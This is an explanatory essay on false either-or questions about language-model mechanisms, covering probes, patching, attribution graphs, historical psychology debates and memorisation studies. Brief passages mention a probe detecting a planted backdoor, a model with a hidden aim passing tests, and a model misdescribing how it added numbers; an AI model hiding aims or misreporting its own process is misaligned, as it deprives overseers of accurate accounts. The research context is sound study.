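# False dichotomies in arguments about what neural networks are really doing

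## What are people arguing about when they ask what a neural network is really doing?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Given "36 + 59 =", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces 95 without writing out any intermediate steps. It learned to add, along with its other abilities, by training on a large amount of text, without anyone programming it to do so.

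Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives two obvious first guesses about how a model adds numbers. Perhaps the model has memorised a huge addition table and looks up the answer, or perhaps it follows the longhand method taught in school, including carrying.

A network that answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 could have memorized the sum or calculated it. Even a perfect score on every sum of two whole numbers below 100 wouldn't settle which, since there are only 10,000 such sums and a large network could easily memorize them all. Asking the model doesn't help much. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its internal activity pointed to a rough estimate of the sum and a separate calculation of the last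 digit, done in parallel.

The dispute is about the model's mechanism, the internal process that turns a given input into an output. Anyone who has the network's weights (the numbers that learning adjusts) can record every value inside it and change any of them at will, which no one can do with a brain. This access should make the dispute easier to settle, but it is hard to work out from all those values what process the network is carrying out.

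### From text to prediction

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. A table then converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token position and pass all the vectors through a stack of layers.

The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer in two steps. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling, they are:

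h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. This lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to the total.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query by its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, converts the products into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values using those weights. In "36 + 59 =", the model has to produce the answer at the equals sign, and only attention can carry information about 36 there.

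The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. According to Barez and colleagues, they often recall facts and turn some features into others. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for a property of the input or intended output, such as "this number ends in 6". Researchers look for directions because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

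After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so if the logit for "95" is 2 higher than the logit for "96", "95" is about 7.4 times as probable. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

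### Where the mechanism comes from

That description contains no arithmetic. Any ability the model has to do sums is in its weights, which start out random. During the first and longest phase of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a passage. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly so that the token that actually follows would have had a higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

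Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a network's training objective reveals little about how the network meets it. They therefore reject the tempting inference that a network trained to predict the next word must be doing word statistics, which assumes that the simplest explanation of its good guesses is a gigantic tally of which words follow which. Their argument seems right, but it also means that the objective doesn't imply that the network does anything more sophisticated than keep a tally.

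After this phase, a model can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers make it one by training the same weights further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical sequence. The developers fine-tune the model on worked examples, many with long written-out thinking, and then tune it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever it wrote in the successful attempts more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the reasoning habits of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to this kind of training, and stresses that nobody programmed those habits in.

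This last stage produces reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The mechanism is the same as before. Each token in the chain of thought becomes part of the input, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

Later training can change a model's behaviour considerably. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a version of the Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) scored 80.2 after fine-tuning and 89.6 after reinforcement learning and another round of preference training. Its developers also mixed prompts with thinking switched on and off, so the same weights can answer in either mode. A finding about how a model works therefore applies to a particular version in a particular mode, and may or may not carry over to others.

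### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. To test whether a model represents the last digit of a sum before giving its answer, a researcher runs thousands of sums through the model, records the residual stream at some layer, and trains a probe to predict the digit from the recordings. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the information is present at that layer.

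A probe can find information that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of the method. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. The probe may also compute the answer itself. If a model records a 6 and a 9, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to add them and report the last digit of the sum, 5, even if the model never adds them. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's result is weak evidence about what the model computes.

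For some purposes, it is enough to know that a network contains a piece of information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, a bad behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. Simple probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score of over 99% on AUROC, a standard measure of detection, without explaining how the backdoor works. But to show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on the network and see the output change.

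Ablation is the bluntest intervention. The researcher switches off part of the network, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measures what happens. If the model can no longer add, its adding depended on that part somehow, but the part may not do any adding itself, just as a calculator's power cable does no arithmetic. Good experiments therefore also check unrelated tasks and compare the damage with that from removing random parts of the same size. If the model can still add, the part may still have been in use, because networks often carry the same information along several routes.

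Activation patching replaces a piece of internal activity with activity from another input. Geiger and colleagues, who call it an interchange intervention, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two at some internal location and then adds the third. To test this:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activity at that location.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is normally 6, and paste in the saved activity on the way through.
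3. See whether the output is now 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the location holds the sum of the first two numbers and the rest of the network uses it as that sum. This test is much stricter than ablation because it predicts a specific wrong answer, not just that the network will perform worse. Geiger and colleagues also applied the test to two real models that judged whether one English sentence follows from another. The more accurate model (88% correct) partly matched the logical structure they had proposed, and the less accurate one (46%) did not.

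Patching has limits too. The experimenter must choose the layer, the position and the pairs of inputs, and a successful swap does not rule out other routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

All of these tools require a starting guess, and attribution graphs are a way to generate one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a more readable substitute for a model's MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute has up to 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the logit of the answer, then discard the weak links to leave a diagram of steps. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small test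 model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for each word's first letter, to features for the whole acronym. When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" in the original model, the features for beginning the acronym with "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

That last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output by different means. The largest substitute for the small test model, run by itself, picked the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. For any one prompt, the researchers make up the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also take the attention weights as given, though sometimes those weights are the entire explanation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the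 graph for Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is presumably that it came after "Aunt" the first time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. The examples are therefore good evidence that a mechanism exists in a model, but poor evidence of how common it is.

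### The either-or questions

Public arguments about language models rarely get as far as these tools. They usually begin with a two-option framing, a question or argument that allows only two answers about how a network works. Five of them come up again and again:

- Lookup or computation: does the network retrieve something stored for this input or a close match, or does it work the answer out?
- Heuristics or algorithm: does it rely on simple rules that each cover some inputs and merely favour some answers, or on a procedure that is right for every input in a stated class?
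- Parrot or world model: does it stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning, like the "stochastic parrot" of a 2021 label, or does it use an internal representation of how some domain is arranged or changes?
- Retrieval or reasoning: when a model solves a problem in several steps, is it recalling a solution from its training data or deriving one?
- Reacting or planning: does it choose each word from the preceding text alone, or does it settle on something further ahead and write towards it?

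The pairs overlap. The argument over 36 + 59 falls under "lookup or computation" if people are interested in the table, and under "heuristics or algorithm" if they are interested in the method.

People care about the answers partly because of safety. Developers can test a model on only a finite number of inputs, and its behaviour on other inputs after release depends on its mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot establish that it lacks one. A model with a hidden aim might also behave well throughout testing. Someone who thinks of the model as a store of memorised text will see little reason to look for hidden aims, while someone who thinks of it as a planner may suspect one behind every odd output.

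Forecasts of what a model will be able to do depend on the same pictures. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has an addition table, it should fail at any sum outside the table and improve only as fast as its training data grows. If it has a general procedure, it should have no special trouble with seven-digit sums it was never trained on. These are predictions about generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. People make the same kind of prediction, with far more at stake, when they forecast whether AI systems will be able to do original research.

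## When is a two-option question a false dichotomy?

People conclude B from "A or B" and "not A", which works only if the options are exhaustive, meaning that at least one of them must hold. They also conclude "not B" from "A or B" and "A", which works only if the options are exclusive, meaning that at most one can hold. People arguing about neural networks seldom check either condition. For example, someone sees a model solve a sum that can't have been in its training data and concludes that it must have learned the school method. Someone else sees a model reproduce a memorised passage and concludes that it doesn't reason.

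A two-option question is a false dichotomy if both options can be true, both can be false, or the options have no settled meaning. When both are true, it is often because they describe different things.

A network that multiplies might store the products of single digits, as children do, and combine them by a general procedure when the numbers are longer. Asking whether it uses lookup or computation is then a false dichotomy, because it uses both. A researcher who found only the stored products or only the combining steps would report that part as the whole answer.

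Asking whether Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with an addition table or the longhand method is a false dichotomy, because the model appears to use neither.

Some two-option questions use terms that aren't settled. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) borrow a rule of thumb from earlier psychologists: an imaginary animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots. A tiny network can apply this by adding up three inputs, each 0 or 1, and answering "builder" when the total reaches 2. We could ask whether the network follows a rule or judges how closely the animal resembles a typical builder. Both descriptions fit every answer it will ever give, so the question has no answer until someone explains what else would count as following a rule. The term "stochastic parrot" is similarly unsettled, because people use it for several different claims.

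The remaining fault is that the options describe different things, as in the question "Does the model predict the next token, or does it reason?"

### Objectives, matrices and mechanisms

"It only predicts the next token" describes the objective of the first phase of training, and the formula for that objective supports Beckmann and Queloz's warning against inferring a mechanism from an objective. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually came next, training tries to reduce the loss −log p, which depends on the inside of the network only through p. Suppose one network has memorised every sum of two whole numbers below 100, and another works them out by carrying. If both give the right answer a probability of 1, both have a loss of zero. The objective therefore doesn't distinguish between the two methods, though the network's size, its starting weights and the details of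 training may well favour one.

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) likewise argue that next-token prediction is how a model acquires language and implies nothing about how the model uses it. They add that this does not establish that current models have any particular ability. They also note that researchers can predict fairly well how the loss falls as models and datasets grow, but much less well how those models will perform on tests of reasoning. Knowing precisely how well a model predicts text therefore leaves much unknown about what it can do, and even more about how it does it.

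The slogan can also refer to the output, since a language model produces one token at a time, but that doesn't show how the model chooses each token. A chess program also produces one move at a time, whether it searches a million positions or chooses at random. The slogan is out of date as a description of training for reasoning models, because their last stage of training rewards correct answers to whole problems.

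"It multiplies matrices" is true of every transformer, including an untrained one whose weights are random and whose output is gibberish. Training changes the numbers in the matrices, but not how many multiplications the network does or in what order. A description that fits the network equally well before and after it learned to add can't explain how the network adds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle a debate about causal mechanisms by redescribing the model in terms of next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. Settling such a debate requires interventions on the system itself.

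The arrangement of a model's matrices limits what the model can compute. A model with 40 layers, for example, can't carry out a thousand steps that each depend on the one before unless it writes out intermediate text. That limit comes from the number of layers, and nobody could deduce it just from knowing that the model multiplies matrices.

### Don't we already know how they work?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think that much of this talk of unknown mechanisms is a mistake. They call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines that people designed and built. They argue that we know the structure of these networks because we made it, and that we also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function we ask them to approximate.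 Each unit does roughly what logistic regression does, a standard statistical method that nobody finds mysterious, and Guest and colleagues ask why thousands of such units should be any different. On their account, the part we don't understand is the data that training has compressed into the model. Unpredictability doesn't show ignorance either, since pendulums and databases can also surprise the experts who understand them. They suspect that people use the word "understanding" to sell AI products by making them look uncanny.

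Much of this is right. "Nobody knows how it works, so it might have a mind" is a bad argument, and companies do stand to gain from mystique. But the three things that Guest and colleagues say we know leave a gap, which is easiest to see with the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr set out around 1980 and illustrated with a cash register.

- At the computational level, the question is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices.
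- At the algorithmic level, the question is how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might use binary.
- At the implementational level, the question is what physically does the work, such as gears or transistors.

A network's purpose and target function belong to the computational level, and its units and connections belong to the implementational level. These leave out the algorithmic level, where people ask whether a model looks answers up or works them out. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure but not the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, which is why researchers typically don't know how a model performs a given task.

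Even a computational-level description of a network is uncertain, because the function the network computes may differ from the one we trained it to approximate. For example, if two networks give the same answer for every sum below 100 but different answers for 412 + 391, at most one of them is computing addition.

A single logistic regression unit can't compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", whatever its weights, but three units together can. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, so fully understanding one unit doesn't tell you how the whole network behaves. Describing a network as compressed data doesn't help much either, because a file of a million sums can be compressed into a smaller table or into a short program that adds. Which of these a network has is a question about its algorithm.

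Some of the disagreement is about the word "mechanism". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen: a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. If the parts are units and weights, anyone with the model file has the whole mechanism. If the parts are features and circuits, most of the mechanism is unknown for large models, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. So "Do we understand neural networks or not?" is a false dichotomy. Guest and colleagues are right that the units and weights are known, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows how a particular model does addition.

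### Twenty questions in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem long before there were language models. In 1972 the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell commented on papers by leading experimenters at a symposium, and the commentary was published as *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973). Newell admired the papers but could not see how their findings would ever fit together. Newell argued that experimenters treated science as a game of twenty questions, in which they settled one yes-or-no question and went on to the next. The paper lists 24 of the oppositions then in use, including nature versus nurture, serial versus parallel processing, and analog versus digital. Newell concluded from how such questions had fared that "clarity is never achieved".

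In one of Newell's examples, people hear different items in each ear at the same time and find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items pair by pair. In 1958 Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Researchers then wrote hundreds of papers on whether switching was the cause. A 1972 article instead explained the effect by how long each item has to stay in memory, and Newell was confident that this wouldn't settle the matter either.

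Newell thought researchers should "never average over methods", because the same person can do the same task by quite different methods. Suppose ten people each jump from total ignorance to full knowledge of an answer, each on a different trial. The group average climbs smoothly, ten points at a time, which looks like gradual learning even though none of the ten learned gradually. In one of the symposium papers, on how fast people count a few dots at a glance, the time per dot fell from 66 to 25 milliseconds once the experimenter looked at a single subject and left out the trials with eye movements. Averages over language-model tests can mislead in the same way. A score of 70% on addition could come from a table that covers 70% of the sums, or from a general procedure that fails on 30% of them.

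Newell proposed three remedies: models complete enough to perform the whole task, a thorough study of one complex task such as chess, or a single program that does many different tasks. People who study language models start with a complete working system that they can record at every step, which Newell would have envied. But this doesn't automatically give them what Newell called the control structure, which determines which operation runs when. If they find a stored table and a calculating circuit in the same model, their explanation is incomplete until they know what makes the model use one or the other.

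Newell (1983) later wrote that the habit persists partly because scientific communities polarise around issues, as political ones do, and usually pose them as dichotomies.

### Rules, similarity and neither

Psychologists often ask whether people classify things by rules or by similarity. You might classify a new animal as a dog because you know that furry things that bark are dogs, or because the most similar animal you remember was a dog. Hahn and Chater asked whether these two options are distinct, whether they are exhaustive, and whether researchers can tell them apart by experiment.

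It is surprisingly hard to keep these distinct. A procedure for measuring similarity is itself a kind of rule. And any rule R can pass for a measure of similarity. Let the dissimilarity D(x, y) be 0 when R gives the same output for x and y, and 1 when it doesn't. "Treat similar things alike" now has exactly the same effect as the rule. Hahn and Chater rescue the distinction by asking how a system compares a new case with what it has stored:

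| | Stored item is more general than the new case | Stored item is as specific as the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Match must be exact | Rule | Memory bank |
| Match can be partial | Some theories of prototypes | Similarity |

What people call lookup in a language model includes both exact and close matches to stored items. Hahn and Chater also require that the system contain the stored item and use it. The planets move in accordance with Newton's laws without storing or using them, whereas a motorist who stops at a red light knows the regulation. A network whose answers all fit a rule, like the planets, may not contain or use that rule.

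Rules and similarity don't exhaust the options. Hahn and Chater argue that standard neural networks of the time used neither. Such a network keeps no record of past inputs, and it doesn't compare its weights with the new input; activity just flows through it. Similar inputs do lead to similar outputs, but similar rocks also make similar splashes without any comparison taking place. This conclusion may not carry over to transformers, where an attention head's comparison of a query with earlier keys looks rather like partial matching to specific items, at least within the current text. But because a third possibility exists, ruling out similarity isn't enough to show that a network uses rules.

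Experiments can separate the options less often than psychologists had hoped. In one kind of study, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. When they see a shape larger than any in training, they press for longer than they did in training. This is strong evidence against the view that they respond by similarity to remembered cases, because the most similar case would call for a shorter press. It isn't evidence for a stored rule, though, since a network with a single weight would do the same. If training on inputs from 1 to 5 sets the weight to 2, an input of 10 gives an output of 20. Hahn and Chater conclude that refuting one account gives only limited support to the other, and they put more trust in converging lines of evidence.

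Tenenbaum argued in 1999 that rules and similarity are both special cases of one Bayesian method of learning, but that the distinction may still be useful at the algorithmic level. In Marr's terms, two processes can compute the same thing in different ways. *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005) later proposed a unified treatment. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that it defined the two processes by what had been a consequence of each. Defining "reasoning" as success on unfamiliar problems does the same. A good test score then proves by definition that the model reasons, but is not evidence about its mechanism.

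### The past tense

The longest-running dispute of this kind was about English verbs. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense, without any explicit rule for adding "-ed". They trained it first on 10 very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. It learned both kinds, but for a while it made errors like "comed" on verbs it had previously got right, as children do.

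Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the childlike errors came from the sudden change in the training verbs, which has no counterpart in a child's life, and that some of the network's other errors, such as "membled" for "mailed", were nothing like a child's. Pinker later defended a two-route account, in which a rule adds "-ed" to any verb unless memory supplies an irregular form first. But people who hear an invented verb such as "spling" sometimes offer "splang" or "splung" as its past tense, which they can't have memorised. To explain this, the two-route account needed a memory route that worked by similarity to known verbs, much as the network did.

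Evidence from brain damage seemed to favour two routes. Some patients had more trouble with irregular verbs, and others with regular or invented ones. Hahn and Chater warn against over-interpreting a similar pattern in reading. In 1999, Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg reproduced the past-tense pattern in a single network by damaging it in different places. Likewise, if ablating one part of a language model hurts the exceptions and ablating another hurts the regular cases, the parts differ in some way, but they needn't be a memory and a rule.

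In 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes proposed an account that neither side had been defending, in which a single route handles both regular and irregular verbs using many rules, each with its own degree of reliability. The account fitted people's judgements of invented verbs well. Both sides had treated two separate questions as one, namely whether there are one or two routes and whether verbs are handled by rules or associations, and had mostly considered only two of the possible combinations.

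Modern networks haven't settled the debate over how people learn the English past tense. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a newer kind of network learns the verbs almost perfectly and avoids most of the mistakes earlier networks made. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that copies of that network trained from different random starting weights disagreed about invented verbs, and that even their combined answers matched people's judgements less well than Albright and Hayes's rules did. By then the useful work was comparing particular models on particular verbs.

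### Wishful names and the word "just"

People can also assume an answer to a question about mechanism through their choice of words. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". The online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes McDermott's target as the researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what needs to be shown. McDermott thought the researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it does some part of understanding. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, this was one of three mistakes in AI research that McDermott's paper attacked.

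Interpretability researchers name a feature after looking at the text that activates it. If a feature is active on passages about lying, the obvious name is "deception". Readers may then suppose that the model is deceiving someone whenever the feature is active, although the feature may only respond to lying as a topic. If the researcher called it "feature 34" instead, they would have to show that strengthening it makes the model lie before linking it to deceptive behavior.

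The word "just" causes the opposite error. Someone who says "it's just autocomplete" or "it's just matrix multiplication" adds to a true description the unsupported claim that nothing more interesting is true of the model. An easy check is to delete the word. "It multiplies matrices" is still true, but no longer seems to show that the model can't reason. The word is sometimes justified. If researchers found that a stored table accounted for every answer a model gave, "it's just a table" would be a fair report.

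Four tests will catch most false dichotomies about networks:

1. Describe an experiment for which the options predict different results. If nobody can, the terms need better definitions, and a definition that merely restates the test score won't do.
2. Check that both options are about the mechanism. A training objective, an output format or a hardware operation is compatible with either answer.
3. Look for both options in the same network, on different inputs and in different parts, before averaging anything.
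4. Ask for direct evidence of B. Evidence against A isn't enough unless someone has ruled out everything else.

An either-or question that passes all four is a good one, and worth the trouble of an experiment.

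## Does a language model look answers up or compute them?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation entirely by lookup. A large team of programmers writes out every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour and records them on tape. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

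Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, so his machine only had to be logically possible, and its size didn't matter much. He started from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's talk. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Size matters more for the claim that a real language model is a giant lookup table, because the model has to fit on a computer.

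### How big would the table be?

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive this many different prompts of 20 tokens:

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94

Twenty tokens is about a sentence, and current models accept many thousands. A model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 of them.

How many entries would fit depends on how much each weight can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random data, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, but if the figure holds for a model with a trillion, that model can store about 3.6 trillion bits. Specifying one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the model has room for roughly 230 billion one-token answers, even if the prompts take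 up no space.

A table could leave out most of the 10^94 prompts because they are gibberish. But Block's arbitrary guess of 10^15 meaningful sentences would still be over 4,000 times too many to store. Pairs of these sentences would make 10^30 prompts, so no language model has a stored answer for every sensible prompt.

A model could still store very large partial tables. *Next-token Prediction Capacity* proves that a transformer can fit any set of next-token data with close to the fewest weights possible, so the architecture allows it to store a table. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database that accompanies Wikipedia.

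A lookup table can also cover every case of a narrow task. There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, and each takes under 8 bits to store, so at 3.6 bits per weight the whole table would take about 21,000 weights. A table for all pairs of whole numbers below ten million would take over 600 trillion weights.

A table could also store answers by features of a prompt instead of its exact words. Wolfram (2023) describes ChatGPT as doing something like finding every earlier occurrence of a text and counting which words came next, except that it looks for text that matches in meaning. Suppose a model's early layers reduce each prompt to one of 10,000 subjects and one of 100 kinds of question. A table of a million entries would then cover an unlimited number of prompts. The counting argument doesn't rule out this version, but the model would still have to work out the subject and the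 kind of question from wordings it has never seen, and a table of wordings can't do that, for the reason just given. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this sort of lookup, often called approximate retrieval, is one way of using internal representations, not an alternative to them.

### What models recite

Language models store some text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures how likely a model is to continue a passage from a book with exactly the right 50 tokens. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each token would get all 50 right about once in 10^15 attempts, so frequent success is good evidence of memorisation. The 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, and all of a few. The amount memorised varies greatly from book to book,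 and smaller models memorise less.

Checking only for exact copies misses some of what a model has stored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports one passage for which the measured chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy with at most five small edits was 86%.

### Facts as a sum

Facts are harder to classify than recited passages. A model can complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" only if training has stored some link between the name and the sport. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that models answer such questions by adding up several contributions, most of which couldn't produce the answer alone, rather than by retrieving a single entry. They worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights.

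Earlier research had found that MLPs in the early layers add many facts about a person to the residual stream at the end of the name, before the model has processed what the prompt asks. After that, several kinds of component act at the final position:

- Subject heads attend to "Michael Jordan" and raise the logits of things connected with him, such as "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and raise the logits of many sports, whoever the person is.
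- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs raise the logits of many sports too.

Some invented numbers show why adding these up works:

| Contribution to the logit | basketball | NBA | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Michael Jordan" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From "plays the sport of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither row picks out the answer, but in the total "basketball" is clearly ahead.

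Because the residual stream is a sum, Chughtai and colleagues could calculate how much each head added to each logit, and which words in the prompt the contribution came from. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's words contributed over ten times as much as the relation's. Subject heads also promote irrelevant answers. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit for "basketball", which is hard to explain if the model looks up the whole question in a table. The researchers also patched the main relation heads and found no average loss of performance, which suggests that those heads don't depend on the subject. The separation between subject and relation heads seems less clean in larger models.

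Lookup versus computation is a false dichotomy here, because the model does both. It looks up a stored link between Jordan and basketball, and it adds scores to select that link from everything else it has stored about Jordan. The relation heads are a heuristic in the strict sense, since they favour sports without determining which one.

### Teaching a model false sums

Memorised answers are usually correct, so it is hard to tell whether a model has recalled an answer or worked it out. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching small transformers some wrong answers. They trained one model on 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, and in 5% of the sums they replaced the answer with one that was wrong in every digit. For example, the training data might contain 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the true sum is 5485. No method of addition gives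 7143, so the model could only learn that answer by memorising it.

By the end of training, the model reproduced almost all the false answers and also got almost all of 10,000 new sums right. The training data covered 0.25% of the 16 million possible sums in that range, so a table of training sums can't explain the new answers.

The model learned to add before it learned the exceptions. About 4,000 steps into training, it gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, though it had seen only false answers to them. It switched to the false answers after step 5,000.

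Du and colleagues then checked whether the trained model still computed the true answers. They took the residual stream partway through the network, converted it to logits as the model normally does after its last layer, and read off the highest-scoring first digit. One layer before the end, this digit was the true one for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised false one for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So for many of these sums, the last layer replaced the correct digit with the memorised false one.

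A digit that researchers can read may still play no part in the output, so the team used another task to test whether an intermediate result affects the answer. A second model learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, so the correct answer is Helen, but again some of the training answers were false. A table that went straight from the question to a false name would not involve Drew. When the researchers removed the directions that encoded the intermediate person, the model became much worse at giving the memorised false names, though not as much worse as it became at answering new questions correctly. The circuits for correct and memorised answers overlapped heavily, and the circuit for correct answers seemed to be contained in the one for memorised answers.

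In the addition model, the researchers could see some of the exceptions in individual neurons. One neuron is normally active when a sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. After the model memorised that answer, the neuron's activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its general pattern remained. When the researchers put back MLP activity from before the model had memorised anything, the model gave far fewer of the false answers and still added new sums correctly.

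When the model gives 6108 for that sum, it is looking the answer up, because it has stored something for that particular input. But it has stored small corrections to a calculation, spread over many components. Du and colleagues found that switching off important attention heads generally weakened the memorised answers without eliminating them, as one would expect if retrieval did not depend on any single component. Their models had only four or eight layers and were trained only on these tasks, so a large language model may store its exceptions differently.

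### Removing the weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorisation from more general abilities in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If the weights move a small distance d from a minimum of the loss, the loss rises by about ½cd², where c is the curvature in the direction of the move. A small move therefore raises the loss sharply when c is large and has little effect when c is close to zero.

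Recall of a memorised passage is fragile, so the curvature for that passage is high in some directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage and 0 for 999,999 others, its average curvature is 0.001. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Averaging over a lot of text therefore separates directions that many inputs share, which have high curvature, from directions that few inputs use, which have low curvature.

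Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. In the MLPs of three layers, they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. They then compared the edited model with the original:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Questions about facts, from memory | 74–86% |
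| Questions about facts, with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

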